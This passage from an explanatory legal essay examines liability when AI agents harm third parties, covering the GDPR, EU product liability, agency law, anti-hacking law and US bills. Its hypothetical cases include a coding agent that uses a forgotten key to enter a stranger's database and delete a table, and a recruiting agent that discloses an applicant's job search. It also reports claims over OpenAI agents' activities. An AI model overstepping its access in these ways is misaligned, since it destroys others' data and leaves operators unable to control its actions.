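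A royal commission then obtained internal documents, including legal advice from 2014 that warned against averaging. It found that the scheme caused at least three known suicides, as TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt scheme* reports. The claimants used the new evidence to reopen the case and allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the total at A$548.5 million including costs.

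The second payment is more than four times the first. A change of government in 2022 probably helped, but so did evidence that the claimants could not have obtained by themselves. (The often quoted total cost of A$2.4 billion seems to consist mostly of refunds and cancelled debts, so it overstates what people received for the harm.)

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) limits compensation to victims who register by 6 March 2026, so some may still get nothing from the new settlement. The government at least had a list of the people it had billed, but the owner of an AI agent may have no comparable list.

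### An applicant whom the agent rejects

The applicant whom the recruiting agent mistook for the woman in a court report is also rejected. If the employer tells her why, she can explain the mistake, and a recruiter can reconsider her while the post is open. But she may not know about the search or the letter to her current employer.

The GDPR gives her some help with the search, because an employer that collects data about someone from another source normally has to inform that person within a month. But a notice that mentions only "publicly available sources" won't reveal the mistake, so she needs to see the report itself. The American rule on background checks covers reports from outside companies, so an employer whose own agent searches the web may not have to give her a copy of what the agent found.

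Correcting the prospective employer's file isn't enough, because the error has also gone to her current employer. Under the GDPR, a company that corrects personal data must tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Sending the correction to her current employer would clear her of the court case but confirm that she had applied for another job. Nobody can reverse that disclosure, so if she loses her job over it, the only redress left is compensation.

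Copying the timing of the background-check rule would be better. The employer could stop the agent from acting on anything it finds online until the applicant has had three days to comment. Hiring would be slightly slower, but the applicant would see the court report before it could hurt her application.

### A company whose data the agent deletes

The logistics company has no decision to appeal. It may notice only that a database table is missing, and look for the cause among its own staff.

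Suppose the company backs up the database every night and keeps each copy for 30 days. If the employer phones that afternoon, the company will lose less than a day's data. If the company discovers the loss on its own six weeks later, it will have no copy from before the deletion.

If the table held personal data, the company may have to report the loss within 72 hours under the GDPR, but the AI Act doesn't oblige the employer to warn the company.

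An employer that uses such an agent should therefore name someone to check the log for systems the agent entered without permission and contact those systems' owners. OpenAI has told dozens of third parties about its agents' activities, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so warning third parties is feasible even when there are many. But the warning depends on the agent's owner detecting the problem and admitting it.

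### What a claimant has to prove

If neither correction nor reversal repairs the harm, the applicant and the logistics company will need a legal claim. The main routes require different things, and the last two columns give only a rough idea of how each would go:

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Rejected applicant | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a recognised injury, and a causal link | Difficult, because courts often don't compensate purely financial loss | Plausible, but courts may not treat deleted data as damaged property |
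| Product liability | A defective product that caused a recognised kind of damage | Poor | None under the EU directive |
| Liability for a representative | A wrong by someone acting for the defendant | Only if a person also did wrong | Only if a person also did wrong |
| Discrimination | Worse treatment because of a protected trait, or an unjustified disadvantage for a group | Only if the mistake is linked to such a trait | None |
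| Contract | An agreement, a breach and a loss | Only if the agent made her an offer or promise | None |
| Data protection (EU) | A breach of the rules that caused damage | Probably her best route | Little, since the rules protect individuals |

Negligence disputes are usually about precautions. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. Suppose the coding agent had a 1% chance of destroying a stranger's data worth €500,000, and the employer could have removed forgotten keys from its files for €2,000. The expected loss was €5,000, so by this formula the employer was careless. Courts rarely calculate so precisely, and the logistics company would have trouble estimating the 1%.

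The employer's own impact assessment might contain that estimate. An employer that identified the risk and did nothing is easier to sue than one that never looked for it, so companies have an incentive to write vague assessments. Courts can reduce this incentive by also considering what a proper assessment would have found.

### Defective products

Under product liability, a claimant may not have to prove carelessness but does have to show that the product was defective. Courts are still deciding whether AI systems are products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an American court let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward in 2025.

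The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Providers can remain liable for defects that their updates introduce, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it was defective. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

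These rules suit agents well, but they wouldn't help in either of the two cases. Only individuals can claim, so the logistics company couldn't. They can claim for death, injury, damaged property or destroyed data, but not for data used for professional purposes. If the coding agent had deleted a stranger's family photographs, the stranger could claim her financial loss, which might be small. The directive doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so the applicant couldn't use it to claim her lost wages.

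### The missing employee

Employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the principles of agency law, which cover people who act for others, point towards similar responsibility for AI agents. But Dickinson Wright points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it.

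This prevents the hiring company from blaming the software as if it were a disobedient clerk, but it can also leave the applicant worse off. If a human assistant had carelessly written to her current employer, she could sue the hiring company by proving that the assistant was careless. A program can't be legally careless because it owes nobody a duty, so she has to prove that a person or the company itself was careless.

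The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* discusses two ways to fill this gap. The law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, as the institute proposes. Or a court could treat an agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have. The second option would probably be enough for compensation, provided the company has to pay.

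### Computer-access law

The logistics company could also sue under anti-hacking laws. According to Dickinson Wright, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows a private claim by anyone who loses at least $5,000 through intentional, unauthorised access. The employer could reply that it didn't intend the agent to open the database.

It would be harder to argue that a working key amounted to permission. Baker McKenzie describes a case in which an online marketplace sued the developer of an agent that shopped through customers' accounts. The court provisionally held that the customers' permission didn't necessarily authorise the agent to use the site. It ordered a halt to the agent's use of the site, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

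Two lawsuits over OpenAI's conduct had started by November 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI is contesting the claim. Florida's attorney general wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order might prevent future harm, but it wouldn't compensate a company that has already lost its data.

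### Discrimination and contract

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs sued the company whose software many of the employers used to screen applicants. In 2024 a federal court in California let him argue that Workday, the company, was legally the employers' agent and so liable for discrimination. In 2025 the court let the age discrimination claims proceed for a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling established that Workday had discriminated, but they show that a software provider can't assume that only the employer will be sued.

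The applicant in the recruiting example has a discrimination claim only if her mistaken identity is connected to a protected trait. It might be, because surnames are less varied in some ethnic groups. The US consumer finance regulator warned in 2021 that matching people by name alone was more likely to produce mistakes about Hispanic, Asian and Black people for this reason. She would need figures from many of the agent's searches to prove the connection.

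Contract law can help if the agent promises something. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 lets "electronic agents" form binding contracts if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. Suppose the recruiting agent emails an applicant a job offer that no recruiter approved. She could argue that the agent had "apparent authority" because the employer, by letting it write from an official address, gave her good reason to think it was authorized to make the offer. Her case would be weaker if the agent offered five times the advertised salary.

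### Whether autonomy leaves nobody liable

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information rather than acting on its own, but the same argument has not succeeded since.

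Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. According to Baker McKenzie, the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame other parties.

So a company could still be liable when an agent acts autonomously. The better objection is that the claimant may be unable to identify that company or prove its fault. For example, the logistics company may never learn whose agent used the key. Keith reports that lawyers at a panel in Washington also expected trouble when several parties have modified an open-source model, or when nobody intended the harmful action.

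Suppose the applicant can show that carelessness by one of three parties caused the letter. The evidence suggests a 45% chance that it was the agent's provider, 35% that it was the employer, and 20% that it was the developer of the language model. If she has to prove that a particular defendant was more likely than not responsible, she loses against all three.

Courts have occasionally solved this by shifting the burden of proof. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a man who couldn't tell which of them had hit him. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. A similar rule would help the applicant only if she could first show that each company had been careless, and she would need the companies' logs to do that.

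The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made claims easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. Once a claimant had proved fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised Product Liability Directive has similar provisions, but only for the kinds of damage it covers. For other damage, claimants depend on national law, and most can't rely on a public inquiry, such as a royal commission, to uncover the documents they need.

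### Contracts that shift responsibility

Companies can also decide among themselves who pays. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

Such a term doesn't bind the applicant or the logistics company, since neither signed it. They can still sue the provider, but the provider may demand the money back from the employer if the contract also contains an indemnity. An employer that loses in court may have no claim against the provider, or only a small one. Suppose the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees of €20,000. If the employer owes the logistics company €500,000 because of a fault in the agent, it must pay the remaining €480,000 itself.

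A provider can reasonably refuse to cover mistakes caused by the customer's own instructions and permissions. Making the customer pay for harm from a faulty model update is harder to justify, because only the provider could have tested the update. Courts or legislators could limit contract terms that shift this liability to customers too small to negotiate.

### Bills in Congress

US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would extend the federal hacking law to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know,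 that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

Under the bill, the logistics company wouldn't have to show that anyone meant the agent to break in. But software can't be reckless in the ordinary legal sense, so courts would have to look at what the operator did. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley says he wants to hold users liable when they deploy agents recklessly. Leaving a forgotten key where a coding agent can find it may be careless rather than reckless. And because the bill covers only hacking, it wouldn't apply to the letter to an applicant's current employer.

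Other bills divide responsibility differently. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal product liability claim for AI systems. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that deployers could ask a court to dismiss claims against them if the developer is available and solvent, which leaves the claimant with a defendant who can pay. Deployers may still be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes. The rule would work poorly for the recruiting agent if an employer could avoid liability after connecting it to a mailbox without restrictions, so much would depend on what counts as misuse.

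None of these is law. On 18 November, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed the Hawley–Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act as proposals. Bills lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto a bill.

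### Other ways to assign liability

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt compares AI agents with people who act for others. Someone who delegates work often knows less about it than the person doing it, has to leave that person some discretion, and can't be sure of that person's loyalty. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. He proposes the principles of visibility, liability and inclusivity, which means attention to interests beyond those of the agent's user. These principles describe what a good system would need but don't settle how a court should divide a loss between the employer and the provider.

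The law on animals offers a more definite rule. Enrique Schaerer and colleagues proposed in 2009 that courts treat some robots like domesticated animals. In much of the common-law world, a dog's owner is liable without proof of carelessness if he knew the dog was dangerous, while a tiger's owner is liable whether or not he knew. Suppose the recruiting agent wrote to strangers in 10 of 500 test runs, and the employer used it anyway. Under the rule for dogs, the applicant would have to prove only that the employer knew the results and that a letter from the agent harmed her.

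A rule that holds employers liable only for dangers they know about also gives them a reason not to test. Legislators could avoid this by covering dangers the employer had reason to know about, as the Hawley–Murphy bill does for developers. The analogy is also weaker for agents because a dog usually has one owner who controls it, whereas a provider can change the recruiting agent overnight without telling the employer.

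Strict liability still wouldn't help the applicant much if the liable company couldn't pay. Compulsory insurance could fix that. The panel that Keith describes discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the country's reactor operators contribute to a shared fund, up to a limit.

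Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose 10,000 employers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a €1 million loss. An insurer would expect ten claims a year, and if the losses were independent, it would rarely see more than 17. The premium would need to cover about €1,000 of expected loss per employer. But if they all use the same language model, one faulty update could produce hundreds of claims in a week. A shared fund would help, as would requiring the model's developer to contribute to it.

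Insurers can pay for an agent's damage only if someone can identify the insured company. In IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, Representative Josh Gottheimer draws a comparison with cars, which need insurance and a number plate. His Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for finding and verifying agents on an organisation's network. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would require providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop.

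Some drivers still flee and cannot be traced, so many countries have a fund, paid for by motor insurers, that compensates the people they injure. A similar fund for agents could pay the logistics company without first establishing whose agent used the key. The fund would need evidence that an agent was responsible, since otherwise any company that had accidentally deleted its own data could claim.
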